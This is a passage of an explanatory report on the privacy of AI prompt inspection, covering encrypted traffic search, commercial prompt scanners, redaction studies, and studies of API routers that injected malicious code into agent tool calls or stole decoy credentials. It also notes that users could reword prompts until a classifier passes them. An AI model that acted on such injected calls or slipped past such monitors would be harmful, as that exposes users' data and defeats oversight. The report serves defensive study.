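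| Lastline | 0% | 29.1% | 100% |

So full intrusion detection depends on the mode that can hand over the plaintext. Sherry and colleagues did not measure that mode's speed directly.

The privacy of BlindBox's probable cause mode depends on how rare the search strings are in ordinary traffic. In the experiments, most strings that matched without completing a rule were generic, such as "onmouseover", a common term in web page code. Sherry and colleagues reasonably consider such a match harmless when it reveals only its position to the middlebox. In probable cause mode, the same match would release the key to the whole connection, so one matching word in a long chat could expose everything the user and the model exchanged over that connection.

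### Faster and safer successors

*Embark* (Lan, Sherry and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to companies that rent their network equipment from a cloud provider. Embark encrypts a company's traffic before sending it to the cloud, where the provider can run firewalls, web proxies, load balancers and leak detection without decrypting it. Staff computers need no changes. As Ning and colleagues point out, Embark relies on a gateway at the company that reads all the traffic and the rules. The design would keep an outside inspector from reading prompts, but it gives employees no privacy from their employer.

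*PrivDPI* (Poh, Ning and colleagues, 2019) shortened BlindBox's long setup by replacing the garbled circuits with a faster method whose intermediate results can be reused in later connections. With 3,000 rules, encrypting the rules was 288 times faster than in BlindBox for the first connection and 1,036 times faster over 20 connections. Token encryption was six times slower, but PrivDPI still encrypted more than 17,271 tokens per second. At that rate, the 2,000-character prompt would take a little over a tenth of a second.

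Pine moved the setup to a company gateway, which does it once for everyone behind it. Unlike Embark's gateway, Pine's cannot read the traffic. With 5,000 tokens and 6,000 rules, Ning and colleagues measured 665 milliseconds for a connection from client to server, about 27% less than PrivDPI's 912. Pine also needed 92.3% less communication, because the amount no longer grew with the number of rules. The gateway can also add rules without involving staff computers.

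Pine also hides the rules from the middlebox. A security company might want this if its middlebox runs on somebody else's cloud. Hiding the rules could also help when monitoring prompts, because a list of search strings can itself be confidential. If the law firm's list contained the rival's name, it would reveal a good part of the secret.

Some of the faster designs had security flaws. Ning and colleagues found that if the possible rules in PrivDPI were few enough to guess, the middlebox could create its own valid encrypted rules and search for anything its operator chose. *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team then showed that a dishonest rule author could also break PrivDPI's privacy, and proposed P2DPI as a remedy. Wu and colleagues found that a dishonest rule author could create unauthorised rules in P2DPI too.

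In PrivBox, the rule author and the middlebox each contribute their own secrets to the rules, so neither can turn an approved encrypted rule into a different one alone. Wu and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions, and say that PrivBox restores BlindBox's level of privacy. P2DPI's designers had also claimed that level, so a cautious buyer might still want to wait for other cryptographers to examine PrivBox.

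The extra protection adds time. PrivBox encrypted 4,672 tokens per second, so the 2,000-character prompt would take about 0.4 seconds to encrypt. With 10,000 tokens and 3,000 rules, a first exchange took about 80% longer with PrivBox than with PrivDPI.

PrivBox is faster when text repeats, because it can reuse earlier work on the same tokens. It became faster than PrivDPI when more than about 92% of a set of 8,000 tokens had appeared in previous sessions. Chatbot traffic might often reach that level, since in a long conversation the application mostly resends earlier text.

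### Proving that a prompt follows the rules

In all the systems described so far, the middlebox searches the traffic. In *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2021) instead had the client prove that its encrypted traffic complied with a policy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove that they had solved a sudoku without showing the solution.

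Their main example was DNS, the system that translates a website's name into a network address. Schools, cafes and parents often block unwanted sites by refusing to translate their names. Encrypted DNS prevents this by hiding the names from the local network. In APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022), Grubbs writes that many network operators resisted encrypted DNS because they could no longer scan for malware or filter sites.

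With a zero-knowledge middlebox, the client encrypts its request with TLS 1.3 as usual. It then sends the middlebox a proof that the name in the encrypted request is not on the blocklist. The middlebox checks the proof and lets the request through.

The proof also has to show that the client used the connection's real key. Otherwise a client could invent a key that made the same encrypted bytes look like a harmless request. Grubbs and colleagues designed proofs for TLS 1.3 keys to prevent this.

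In workshop slides, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2022) set out three requirements: the system must not weaken encryption, networks must still be able to enforce their policies, and servers must need no changes. The third would matter a great deal for AI traffic, because a company could install the system on its own computers without every AI provider's cooperation, whereas BlindBox needs software at both ends.

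The client normally has to know a policy to prove that it has followed it. This is a drawback for a security company with secret rules, but it lets the user see what the network forbids. The proof doesn't reveal where a word occurred or how often. But if the client can't produce a proof, the operator may reasonably suspect that the request broke the policy.

Speed has been the main obstacle. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Grubbs and colleagues said their prototype was too slow for interactive web browsing but close enough to make further work attractive. In *Zombie* (2024), Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues presented a faster system that prepares most of each proof while the connection is idle. They described the earlier performance as impractically poor and their own system as on "the verge of practicality".

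In principle, the same kind of proof can cover inputs much longer than a DNS request and policies much more complex than a blocklist. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues list neural networks among the programs whose output someone can prove without revealing the input. An employee's computer could therefore run a classifier on a prompt and prove that the prompt had passed. This would probably take far more computing than a blocklist check. The employee would also have a copy of the classifier and could try different wordings until one passed.

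### Cooperation, matches and the choice of rules

An employer that wants to use BlindBox on chatbot traffic would need the AI provider to build garbled circuits, check tokens on incoming prompts and produce tokens for every answer. The provider has little reason to do this, especially since it already receives the plaintext and can run its own checks.

BlindBox also reveals to the middlebox, by design, how many tokens a packet contains, which strings match and where they occur. It reveals a matching string even if the rest of the rule doesn't apply.

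A single match may reveal the most sensitive fact in a prompt. Suppose the rival in the lawyer's memo is called Halvorsen, and the law firm has put the name on its list to stop leaks. The middlebox's operator would learn from a match that someone at the firm has written about Halvorsen. An operator who knows which manufacturer the lawyer represents might guess the planned purchase from the match alone. The highest price would remain secret unless the match also allowed the operator to decrypt the text.

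The cryptography does not restrict what the rule author may search for, so a list of political slogans works the same way as a list of malware signatures. Sherry and colleagues warn political dissidents not to rely on BlindBox if a government can control both the rule author and the middlebox, because the government could then search for any sensitive term. If the government controls only one of them, the user remains protected.

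That protection is worth having, but it assumes that the rule author is independent of the middlebox's operator. In commercial AI inspection, one company might well both write the rules and run the service. A court might also order a legitimate rule author to add a string, and users wouldn't notice because they can't see the list.

In one use that Wu and colleagues suggest for PrivBox, a multinational company's internet provider searches all the company's traffic with rules from an international police organisation. In another, a copyright administrator supplies the rules to catch people who download videos and pictures without paying. Both examples keep most of the traffic private, but they also show how easily a tool for stopping malware could serve other purposes once it is in place.

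### Strings and meaning

String matching works well if the sensitive information has a fixed form. A law firm could place a distinctive phrase in every confidential document and search outgoing prompts for it, along with client names, project code names or the first line of a private key file. BlindBox could find these strings without reading the prompts that contain none of them.

Small changes to the text can defeat exact matching. If the lawyer types HALVORSEN in capitals, the bytes differ and the rule misses it unless the list also contains that version. If the memo says "the Norwegian pump maker", there may be no string to find. The lawyer could also paste three paragraphs of a marked document and leave out the line with the marker.

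BlindBox also has difficulty matching patterns. A company that wants to block credit card numbers could list its own customers' numbers, but not every possible number. To search for any number in the right format, it would need the probable cause mode and a suitable string nearby to trigger decryption.

The problem is worse for prompt injection and misuse, because whether a text is dangerous depends on what it asks for and the context. An attacker can phrase the same harmful instruction in many ways and in many languages. A list of phrases from known attacks would catch attacks that reuse them word for word, but it would also flag a security researcher's article that quotes them. Single words are also ambiguous, since a prompt containing "poison" may come from a worried parent, a novelist or a murderer.

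When an agent sends data, the recipient matters too. The internal price list in Luo et al.'s example contains the same strings whether the agent sends it to a coworker or a customer.

Inspection of ordinary network traffic already went beyond matching strings when these systems appeared. *SPABox* (Fan, Guan and colleagues, 2017) describes techniques ranging from keyword matching to machine learning. For AI traffic, encrypted string search is a reasonable narrow filter against accidental leaks, but detecting injection or misuse requires a tool that can assess meaning. Assessing meaning usually requires the plaintext, although other researchers have tried to score meaning under homomorphic encryption or to confine the plaintext to an enclave.

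### Whether anyone uses these systems

There is no good evidence that any of these systems is in wide use. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still described decryption at the middlebox as the deployed technique, and BlindBox and its successors as proposals. According to a 2016 Georgia Tech announcement of a talk by Sherry, cloud and internet providers were adopting some of the technologies the talk would cover, but this is too vague to show that anyone had deployed BlindBox.

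Sherry and colleagues foresaw some of the obstacles to adoption. BlindBox replaces HTTPS with a new protocol, so browsers and websites would have to change before a network could benefit. Internet providers that sell data about their customers also have a motive to avoid a system that limits what they can see. Sherry and colleagues thought that privacy laws might force these providers to adopt BlindBox, or that customers might pay for private inspection as a service.

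An employer can more easily use TLS interception, which needs no help from the AI provider and lets the employer search for patterns and run a classifier on the full text. Encrypted search would give staff more privacy, but the employer would have to accept weaker inspection and persuade the AI provider to take part.

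## Commercial prompt scanners: what they see, keep and remove

Today's commercial prompt scanners generally read the plaintext. The loss of privacy depends on which texts the scanner receives, what it stores and how much it withholds from the AI provider. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which has an optional data loss prevention (DLP) scanner, is a useful example because its documentation covers all three. Vendors' documentation is a fair guide to what a product does with a prompt, but not to how many leaks it catches.

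### One request through Cloudflare's gateway

If the law firm's chat application sends the lawyer's memo through Cloudflare's gateway, Cloudflare's servers decrypt it there. According to Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, customers therefore don't have to set up TLS interception to scan this traffic. A company that already uses the gateway for billing or spending limits gives Cloudflare no extra access by turning on the scanner.

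The scanner compares the text with profiles, sets of patterns for material such as card numbers, passport numbers or medical records. According to Cloudflare's *Pricing*, scanning is free on every plan, but the basic version has only two profiles, for financial information and national identity numbers. Neither would detect the name of Halvorsen, the rival company in the memo. For that, the firm would need a custom profile, which requires a security subscription that includes DLP.

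Cloudflare's *Set up Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* lists two possible actions after a match:

- **Block** stops the prompt and returns an error to the application.
- **Flag** lets the prompt through and records the match.

Cloudflare advises customers to start by flagging prompts so that they can see what their rules catch. During that trial, the AI provider still receives everything, and the gateway's log accumulates prompts marked as sensitive.

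The scanner can also check the provider's answer, including any tool calls. If it blocks an answer, the gateway discards it and sends the application an error. This protects the user or the next program from the answer's contents, but the provider has already received the prompt.

Scanning answers makes the application feel slower. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, but Cloudflare's scanner must receive the whole answer before it can release any of it. For applications where this delay is a problem, Cloudflare suggests scanning only the prompts.

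Files are a larger gap. Applications often send images and documents in base64, which encodes a file as a long string of letters and digits. The scanner doesn't decode base64 or follow links. If the lawyer attaches the memo as a file instead of pasting the text, the gateway's operator receives the memo, but the scanner can't find the name Halvorsen in it.

The gateway can also cache answers and reuse them, without another scan, when an identical request arrives. It never caches a blocked answer. But if the firm adds Halvorsen to its rules on Tuesday, an answer cached on Monday stays available until it expires.

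### What the gateway keeps

Cloudflare's gateway logs the text of requests by default. Since March 2026, applications have been able to keep the text of a single request out of the log by adding an instruction (Cloudflare, *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads*, 2026). The instruction doesn't affect Logpush, a separate service that exports logs to a destination the customer chooses, so a developer who forgets about the export may still be sending the text to another system.

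The log also includes blocked requests, and Cloudflare doesn't mention excluding their text from storage. A block can therefore keep the memo from the AI provider but leave a copy in the gateway's log. The log entry also identifies the rule that matched. Administrators can filter the log for blocked requests to investigate leaks, but an intruder with the same access could use the filter to find the most sensitive prompts.

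How long the log lasts depends on when the customer created their first gateway. Customers who did so on or after 24 September 2026 use a newer storage system. According to Cloudflare's *Workers Logs*, this system keeps entries for three days on the free plan and seven on the paid plan.

Older accounts have a limit on the number of log entries, not on how long they are kept. The limit is 100,000 entries in total on the free plan and 10 million per gateway on the paid plan. A firm that sends 10,000 requests each working day would take about four years to fill the log of one paid gateway. When the log is full, the gateway stops saving new entries and keeps the old prompts until somebody deletes them, unless the customer has chosen to delete the oldest entries automatically.

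At the customer's company, people with an administrator role can read the log. Cloudflare also offers a read-only administrator role with access to the full account, so a colleague who can't change any settings could still read the memo.

Cloudflare encrypts exported gateway logs with a key the customer provides. Its instructions for the ordinary log don't mention one, and administrators can read that log in Cloudflare's dashboard, so Cloudflare presumably stores it in a form its own systems can read.

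Other vendors have chosen more private defaults. DreamFactory, which also sells an AI gateway, leaves prompt logging off until the customer enables it for a particular connection. In a product from the security company Check Point, ordinary administrators can't view prompts. Check Point's *Roles* describes one additional role for viewing high-risk prompts and another for viewing all sensitive ones. A company can therefore let most of its security staff manage the scanner without letting them read their colleagues' conversations.

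### From catching leaks to watching staff

A company may install a gateway to stop leaks and later use the same traffic for another purpose, such as tracking spending. In August 2026 Cloudflare added a dashboard that calculates how much each person or agent normally spends on AI. The dashboard doesn't block anyone, but according to Cloudflare's *User Insights*, it flags a session that costs more than twice the user's 95th percentile over the past 30 days and is also among the most expensive 1% in the organisation.

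There is a good security reason for this, since a sudden jump in spending may be the first sign that someone has stolen a credential or that an agent is out of control. But *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Lu, Johnson and Kumar, also described plans to sort prompts by subject, which would make employees' personal use visible. Its example is someone running a side business on company time. By the end of September, the dashboard was grouping conversations by task, according to Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*.

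The dashboard needs no extra setup because it works on traffic that the gateway already handles. An employee who accepted having their prompts scanned for credit card numbers might not expect their employer to learn from those prompts that they were looking for another job.

### An outside auditor for Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio calls an outside auditor only when an agent is about to use a tool. By then the model has already read the user's prompt, so the auditor can't keep the prompt from the model, but it can still stop a harmful action.

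In Microsoft's worked example for developers of such auditors, a user asks an agent to email a customer and, when the agent asks which one, answers John Doe. A tool looks up Doe's address, and the agent then proposes an email to him with a stranger's address in the BCC field. The auditor blocks the email because of the stranger's address.

Microsoft's format requires only the user's message, a definition of the tool, its proposed inputs, and identifiers for the agent and the conversation. The chat history, earlier tool outputs, the agent's reasoning and the user's identity are optional. An auditor must therefore be able to work without them, even though customers can't withhold them.

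In this example, an auditor with a list of approved addresses could find the problem from the tool's name and inputs, which are the only fields that CrowdStrike's product analyses. The product can't remove the stranger's address and let the rest of the email go out, because Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole action. If a customer sets a redaction rule, CrowdStrike reports any match and allows the action unchanged.

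By default, the agent goes ahead if the auditor returns an error or misses the one-second limit, although Microsoft lets administrators block the request instead. Few companies want their agents to stop whenever a supplier's server is slow. But by then the agent has already sent the data, so a slow auditor receives the conversation without providing any protection.

### How much redaction removes

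Blocking a prompt protects it from the AI provider but leaves the user without an answer. Redaction removes only the sensitive details and sends the rest. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang and colleagues built a program that runs on the user's machine and compared eight ways to protect a prompt:

- answering it with a small model on the user's machine;
- redaction, which replaces sensitive details with placeholders;
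- rephrasing by a local model to leave out identifying details;
- random replacement of some words with similar ones;
- running the AI model in an enclave, a region of a processor that the computer's operator is meant to be unable to read;
- running the model's first layers locally and sending only their numerical output;
- homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider compute on encrypted text;
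- splitting the prompt among several servers, none of which can read it alone.

The main results cover local answering, redaction, rephrasing and random replacement, which people can use today on ordinary computers. The team built partial demonstrations of the other techniques, some with simulated timings.

The redactor looks for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address, and uses a language-processing tool to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. It replaces every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder, so the AI model can still follow who did what. The list that links placeholders to real values stays in the program's memory. When the answer arrives, the program puts the real values back and discards the list.

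Agyemang and colleagues tested the techniques on 1,300 invented prompts containing 4,014 labelled spans of text that should stay private. A span counted as leaked if it remained in the outgoing text, whole or as a fragment of at least four characters. The table shows the share of spans that leaked in each of the four prompt classes.

| Class of prompt | Prompts | Sensitive spans | Redaction | Redaction and rephrasing | Both, plus local answering | Prompts answered locally |
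|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 500 | 1,946 | 15.3% | 13.9% | 0.6% | 94.4% |
| Passwords, keys and other secrets | 300 | 730 | 31.8% | 31.6% | 6.4% | 74.7% |
| Identity implied by context | 200 | 220 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 43.6% | 54.0% |
| Proprietary code | 300 | 1,118 | 58.5% | 55.8% | 31.3% | 38.0% |

Random word replacement, added to redaction, changed the result by less than seven percentage points in every class.

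Combining all three methods greatly reduced leaks of personal details, but much of the improvement came from answering prompts locally. Only 28 of the 500 prompts in that class went to an AI provider. For implied identities, local answering alone reduced leaks to 46.8%, and adding redaction and rephrasing reduced them only to 43.6%. So when a prompt with an implied identity did go to the provider, the identity leaked more than nine times out of ten.

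Answering prompts locally can also reduce answer quality, which the experiment didn't measure. The local model had only three billion parameters, and the prompts came from 64 templates, many of them simple. Real legal or programming work would probably need a stronger model more often.

Redaction can make answers worse too. A small model compared answers to 50 prompts with answers to their redacted versions, and it picked the answer to the original 78% of the time for personal details and 80% for secrets. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss in quality modest. That may understate it, although these percentages don't measure how much better the answers were. Redaction added less than 50 milliseconds, while rephrasing took about two seconds.

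### Why some secrets are hard to remove

Detectors can easily find details with a fixed format. Simple patterns caught every email address and Amazon access key in the tests, but missed every password and name, which have no regular form. Name recognition helped considerably, but 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names still got through intact.

Companies can close some of these gaps easily. About 80% of the employee numbers leaked before the team added a pattern for their format, and none leaked afterward.

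Proprietary code is harder to redact because sensitive material appears throughout it. The labelled spans included internal function names, database layouts and project code names. An internal function name looks much like a public one, so a detector can't recognise it by its form. Even if the redactor replaced every name, the program's logic would remain, and the model needs it to fix a bug.

Text can reveal an identity without including a name. If the redactor replaced Halvorsen with a placeholder, the lawyer's memo might still describe a manufacturer that plans to buy a smaller Norwegian pump maker. Someone who knows the industry could probably identify both companies. The redactor could also remove the country, the product and the relationship between the firms, but that would leave little to summarise. The redactor would probably still leave in the highest price the client would pay,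 since its patterns and name recognition don't detect sums of money.

Counting leaked fragments measures this problem poorly, because text that implies an identity shares ordinary words with almost any rewording. Agyemang and colleagues therefore asked a small language model whether 20 of the redacted prompts still identified the same person or organisation. It answered yes for 95% after redaction and for all 20 after rephrasing. However, the sample is tiny, and the model answered yes for only 95% of the original prompts, in which the identity was fully intact.

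Human readers may give a more favourable result. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) tested a redactor for agents and found that a language model's judgments barely agreed with those of human annotators. The model concluded that redaction had left the facts intact, but the annotators judged that readers could still infer only 24–53% of them, down from 100% before redaction. The tests used different material, so they don't give a corrected figure for LLM-Redactor, but they suggest that 95% is too pessimistic.

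Even 24% is a lot if the fact is a planned takeover. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, warn that redaction can give people a false sense of security, because the same words may be harmless in one setting and revealing in another. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than half didn't discuss the limits of their methods. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were for general chatbot use rather than a particular field such as law or medicine.

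### Who does the redacting

LLM-Redactor's results apply to a program that runs on the user's own machine. If the lawyer used it, no outside company would receive the details it removed.

An outside scanner has to read the original prompt before it can redact anything. Netskope, a security company, sells a gateway that can mask, hash or encrypt sensitive details in a prompt before it reaches the AI provider. If the detectors were equally good, this could reduce what the provider learns as much as local redaction would, but the gateway's operator would still have the full prompt. In the version Netskope describes, redaction doesn't cover files or streamed answers.

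A company can also run the redactor on its own servers. Ganesh and colleagues treat an employer's infrastructure as part of the trusted environment when the concern is an outside AI provider. The law firm could apply one set of rules to everyone without sending the originals to a security supplier, although the firm's administrators might still be able to read them.

Redacting on the user's side can make an outside auditor less effective. In Microsoft's email example, the auditor has to detect that the blind copy is going to someone outside the company. If the user's machine had replaced both addresses with placeholders, the auditor could count two recipients but not identify one as an outsider.

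Agents also need the real details back at some point, since they can't send an email to a placeholder. Ma and colleagues compared restoring the details during planning with waiting until an authorised final step. Early restoration left 51.0% of the protected values readable in the agent's working text, while waiting left 1.6% and made the agent only slightly less helpful. This matters for privacy because agents copy their working text into searches, memory and logs.

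### The case for one scanner in front of many models

The best argument for an outside scanner is that it can keep sensitive data from several AI providers, though one more company reads the prompts. Suppose the law firm's staff use models from five companies. Without a scanner, a careless employee could send a client's passport number to any of them. The firm can prevent this by writing a single rule, which Cloudflare's gateway applies whichever model the employee chooses.

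Modern gateways strengthen this argument. Since November 2026, Cloudflare's customers have been able to give one name to a pool of models, and the gateway can try the next model if a request fails. A single prompt could therefore reach several providers without the user noticing, unless the scanner blocks it first.

A central scanner is also easier to enforce than a redactor on the user's machine, which works only if someone installs it and the application uses it. Cloudflare's DLP rules cover every request through the gateway, and applications cannot exempt individual requests. A small company can start scanning without paying extra or writing its own detectors.

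These benefits apply only to the prompts that the scanner catches. For every other prompt, the gateway is one more party that sees the plaintext and may store a copy. The trade-off is best for a company that uses many AI providers, sends a lot of data in recognisable formats, and turns off the storage of prompt text. A law firm with a single AI provider and a strong confidentiality contract gains much less, especially since its most valuable secrets are facts like the planned purchase, which a scanner may not recognise.

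## Operators that misuse the traffic: API routers and a browser extension

Anyone who sends prompts through an outside service relies on its operator not to misuse them, and researchers have caught some operators misusing them. In tests published in April 2026, nine of 428 routers for AI models added malicious code to the models' responses, and 17 routers handled decoy credentials that someone later used. In a separate case, a browser extension that advertised protection for AI prompts copied whole conversations to its maker's servers. These operators could read as much as an inspection service can. But most of the routers were free, so these cases don't show how often an established security company would misuse prompts.

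### Resellers and their suppliers

An API is the interface that programs use to access an AI model. Many routers resell access to the APIs of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people choose these resellers for lower prices, convenient payment, or models that aren't available in their region.

The router that a developer signs up with may buy access from another router, which may buy from a third. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, every router in such a chain can read the traffic, but the developer's program normally has the address of only the first. A developer who has checked the first router's operator may therefore be trusting several others they have not checked.

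The AI provider can't easily help. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforced a cryptographic check that would let the developer's program detect changes made in transit.

### What the decoys caught

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, which they bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

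To find out whether anyone was stealing from the traffic, the researchers sent decoy credentials through the routers. These were working keys to accounts that the researchers owned and monitored. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use them, so anyone who did had probably taken them from the traffic. The decoys included keys for AWS (Amazon's cloud computing service) and the private key to a wallet of ether, a cryptocurrency.

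| Result | Routers |
|---|---|
| Added malicious code to tool calls | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers that made the tampering harder to detect | 2 |
| Someone used the researchers' AWS credentials | 17 (all free) |
| Someone emptied the researchers' ether wallet | 1 |

The same router may appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. About 2% of the free routers added malicious code. One paid router also did, which is 3.6% of the paid routers, but one case is far too few to tell whether paying makes a router safer.

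Malicious code in a tool call can expose more of a developer's private data than a stolen prompt can, because the code may read files that the developer never sent to any AI model.

The decoys are strong evidence of theft but don't identify the thief. It could have been the router's owner, an employee, an intruder, or another router further along the chain. This makes little difference to the customer, whose credential has been stolen either way. The figure of 17 also counts any use of the AWS keys, so it doesn't show how many thieves would have done serious damage with a real key.

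### Strangers' traffic on the researchers' servers

Liu and colleagues then ran two experiments to find out what happens if an apparently harmless router relies on a bad source of access.

In the first, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share access to AI models. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) with GPT-5.4. They also used it to run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Help Net Security, the traffic in at least one session contained several credentials.

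In the second, the researchers set up poorly secured decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. They recorded more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and people soon added the decoys to working routes. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and these sessions contained 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user for approval.

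The users in those sessions presumably did not know that security researchers were handling their code. A dishonest owner of the same servers could have kept the credentials, or sent harmful commands to 401 agents that would have run them unsupervised. An honest router operator can therefore expose its customers by buying from an untrustworthy supplier, just as it can through flaws in its own software.

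### Twenty routers with no confirmed injection

Wu and colleagues reached a more reassuring result in October 2026. They tested 20 routers (which they call relays) that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. They ran the tests twice, 11 to 18 days apart, and sent the same requests directly to OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

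To look for malicious additions, the researchers asked for ordinary code and set-up instructions, then used software to search the answers for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text. The software flagged 91 answers from the routers. Two of the researchers reviewed them all and found each one harmless, for example because the flagged package was normal for the task. The team confirmed no injection in 3,332 answers.

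If every answer had the same independent chance *p* of containing a confirmed injection, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^3,332. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.09%, which Wu and colleagues give as their upper limit. They warn against relying heavily on this limit, because answers from one router aren't independent and the screening may have missed injections. An operator who tampers selectively could also leave test requests unaltered.

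The other results were less reassuring:

- **Forbidden tool calls.** Four routers returned tool calls although the request had explicitly turned tools off. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from a single router, and none in the second round.
- **Extra input tokens.** Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests.
- **Different answers.** Seven of the ten cheap routers answered test questions differently enough from the official service to fail the researchers' check for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten.

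An operator may have caused the forbidden calls by changing the request or the answer, but a fault in converting between two formats could also have produced them. The official services never returned a forbidden call. The calls named a dummy tool that the researchers had included in the request, and the researchers never ran them. An agent that did run one could take an action its user had ruled out, so Wu and colleagues recommend that the user's own software reject such calls.

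The extra tokens are harder to explain innocently. OpenAI counted 36 input tokens for one short question, while two routers each reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. The operators may have added a long block of hidden instructions to the prompt or inflated the count. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from a router that appeared to wrap each request in text for a coding program.

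Six routers let the researchers check their account balance, and the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. Only one of these six was also among the five with the large surpluses. That router's customers therefore paid for the extra tokens, whether or not any extra text existed.

The difference in answers could mean that some operators sent prompts to a cheaper model than the customer had ordered. If so, the prompts might also have gone to a company the customer never chose, which would matter to a law firm that has a confidentiality agreement with one AI provider. But Wu and colleagues couldn't identify the model behind an answer, and the difference could also have come from changes to instructions or settings. The gap between cheap and expensive routers was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07).

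One router disabled three of the researchers' access keys after an AI model refused a request on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues don't know why. Some resellers may already react to what their customers' traffic contains, without advertising that they inspect it.

### Why both results can be right

The studies tested different routers with different traffic.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
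|---|---|---|
| Routers | 28 paid and 400 free | 20 with published prices |
| Where the researchers found them | Chinese marketplaces, Shopify shops, public communities | Chatbots' recommendations, community lists, web searches |
| Traffic | Agent work with tools and decoy credentials | Single harmless requests |
| Malicious code | 9 routers | None confirmed in 3,332 answers |
| Stolen credentials | Tested | Not tested |

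Wu and colleagues accepted only routers with an English interface, payment by credit card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of at most $15. These criteria would have excluded all the free routers and many of the sellers from whom Liu and colleagues bought access.

The later team also tested only 20 routers. If those had been a random sample from a market where nine in every 428 add malicious code, as in the April tests, the chance of picking none of the bad ones would have been about (1 − 9/428)^20, or 65%. So the later team would probably have found nothing even if both teams had drawn on the same market.

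The difference in traffic between the two studies probably matters more than the difference in their samples. Wu and colleagues sent each request on its own, without credentials or a long history, and never let an agent act on the answer. They note that some attacks may happen only when there is something to steal or an agent to control, and that their result is compatible with the attacks Liu and colleagues found. For the same reason, they advise against pooling the two studies' rates.

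The October results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who only wants chatbot answers from a well-known reseller, but much less so for one who wants to run a coding agent through a free router.

### Stored prompts leave no trace

Neither team could find out whether a router stores conversations. An operator can save a copy of every prompt and still return the model's exact answer at the normal speed and price. Wu and colleagues list storage and credential theft among the risks their tests don't cover.

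Decoy credentials reveal a theft only when the thief uses them. A router that had saved all the researchers' keys for later would have gone undetected. Most sensitive text can't trigger an alert even when a thief uses it. If the lawyer from the earlier example sent the client's memo through a dishonest router, the operator could read the highest price the client would pay and sell that figure to the rival, and the chatbot's summary would still look normal.

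Researchers could plant a unique email address in a prompt and wait for somebody to write to it. A message would be good evidence of a leak, but getting none wouldn't show that the operator had deleted the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that run on the customer's side: a filter that blocks any tool call outside a fixed policy, a detector for unusual answers, and a log that nobody can edit undetected. These can stop some tampering or help investigators after the fact, but they don't prevent the operator from reading the traffic either. To prevent that, a customer has to send less, or use a router that runs on hardware designed to keep the operator from seeing the plaintext.

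Browser extensions are easier to investigate than routers because their code runs on the user's machine, where a researcher can examine it and observe what it sends.

### A free VPN with "AI protection"

In December 2025 Koi Security, a company that sells tools for detecting risky software, searched for browser extensions that could read people's conversations with chatbots and send them elsewhere. One of the top results was Urban VPN Proxy, which had about six million Chrome users and an average of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews. A VPN sends users' internet traffic through the provider's servers to hide their IP addresses from the websites they visit.

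The extension's page in Chrome's store advertised an "AI protection" feature that would check prompts for personal data such as an email address or phone number, check the chatbot's answers for unsafe links, and warn the user. This is a small version of what commercial prompt scanners do.

Koi found that the extension also copied every prompt and answer on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It sent the text to Urban VPN's servers with the time, a conversation identifier, and the name of the service and model. The collection began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed the VPN months earlier got the new code without doing anything.

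The extension kept copying conversations even when a user switched off the warnings and disconnected the VPN, and it had no setting to stop the copying. Researchers said that users could be sure of stopping it only by disabling or removing the whole extension, according to *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, a Russian news report on the case (Antipov, 2026).

Koi then found the same code in three other products from the same publisher: another VPN, an ad blocker and a security tool called Urban Browser Guard. Each of the four products had a Chrome and an Edge version, and these eight extensions had about 6.65 million users on Chrome and 1.38 million on Edge.

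That adds up to just over eight million, but as Antipov notes, the number of people whose conversations Urban VPN collected is unknown. Some users may never have opened a chatbot, and others may have installed more than one of the extensions.

The advertised feature didn't require any of this. A program can scan a prompt for email addresses on the user's own machine, and it needs to send only the link itself to check a suspicious link. A user who read the description could reasonably have assumed that their prompts stayed on their computer.

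### What Urban VPN disclosed

The extension's publisher, Urban Cyber Security, has close ties to BiScience, a data broker that specialises in advertising data. Data brokers collect information about people and sell it or products based on it. Koi describes the publisher as affiliated with BiScience, while The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that BiScience owns it.

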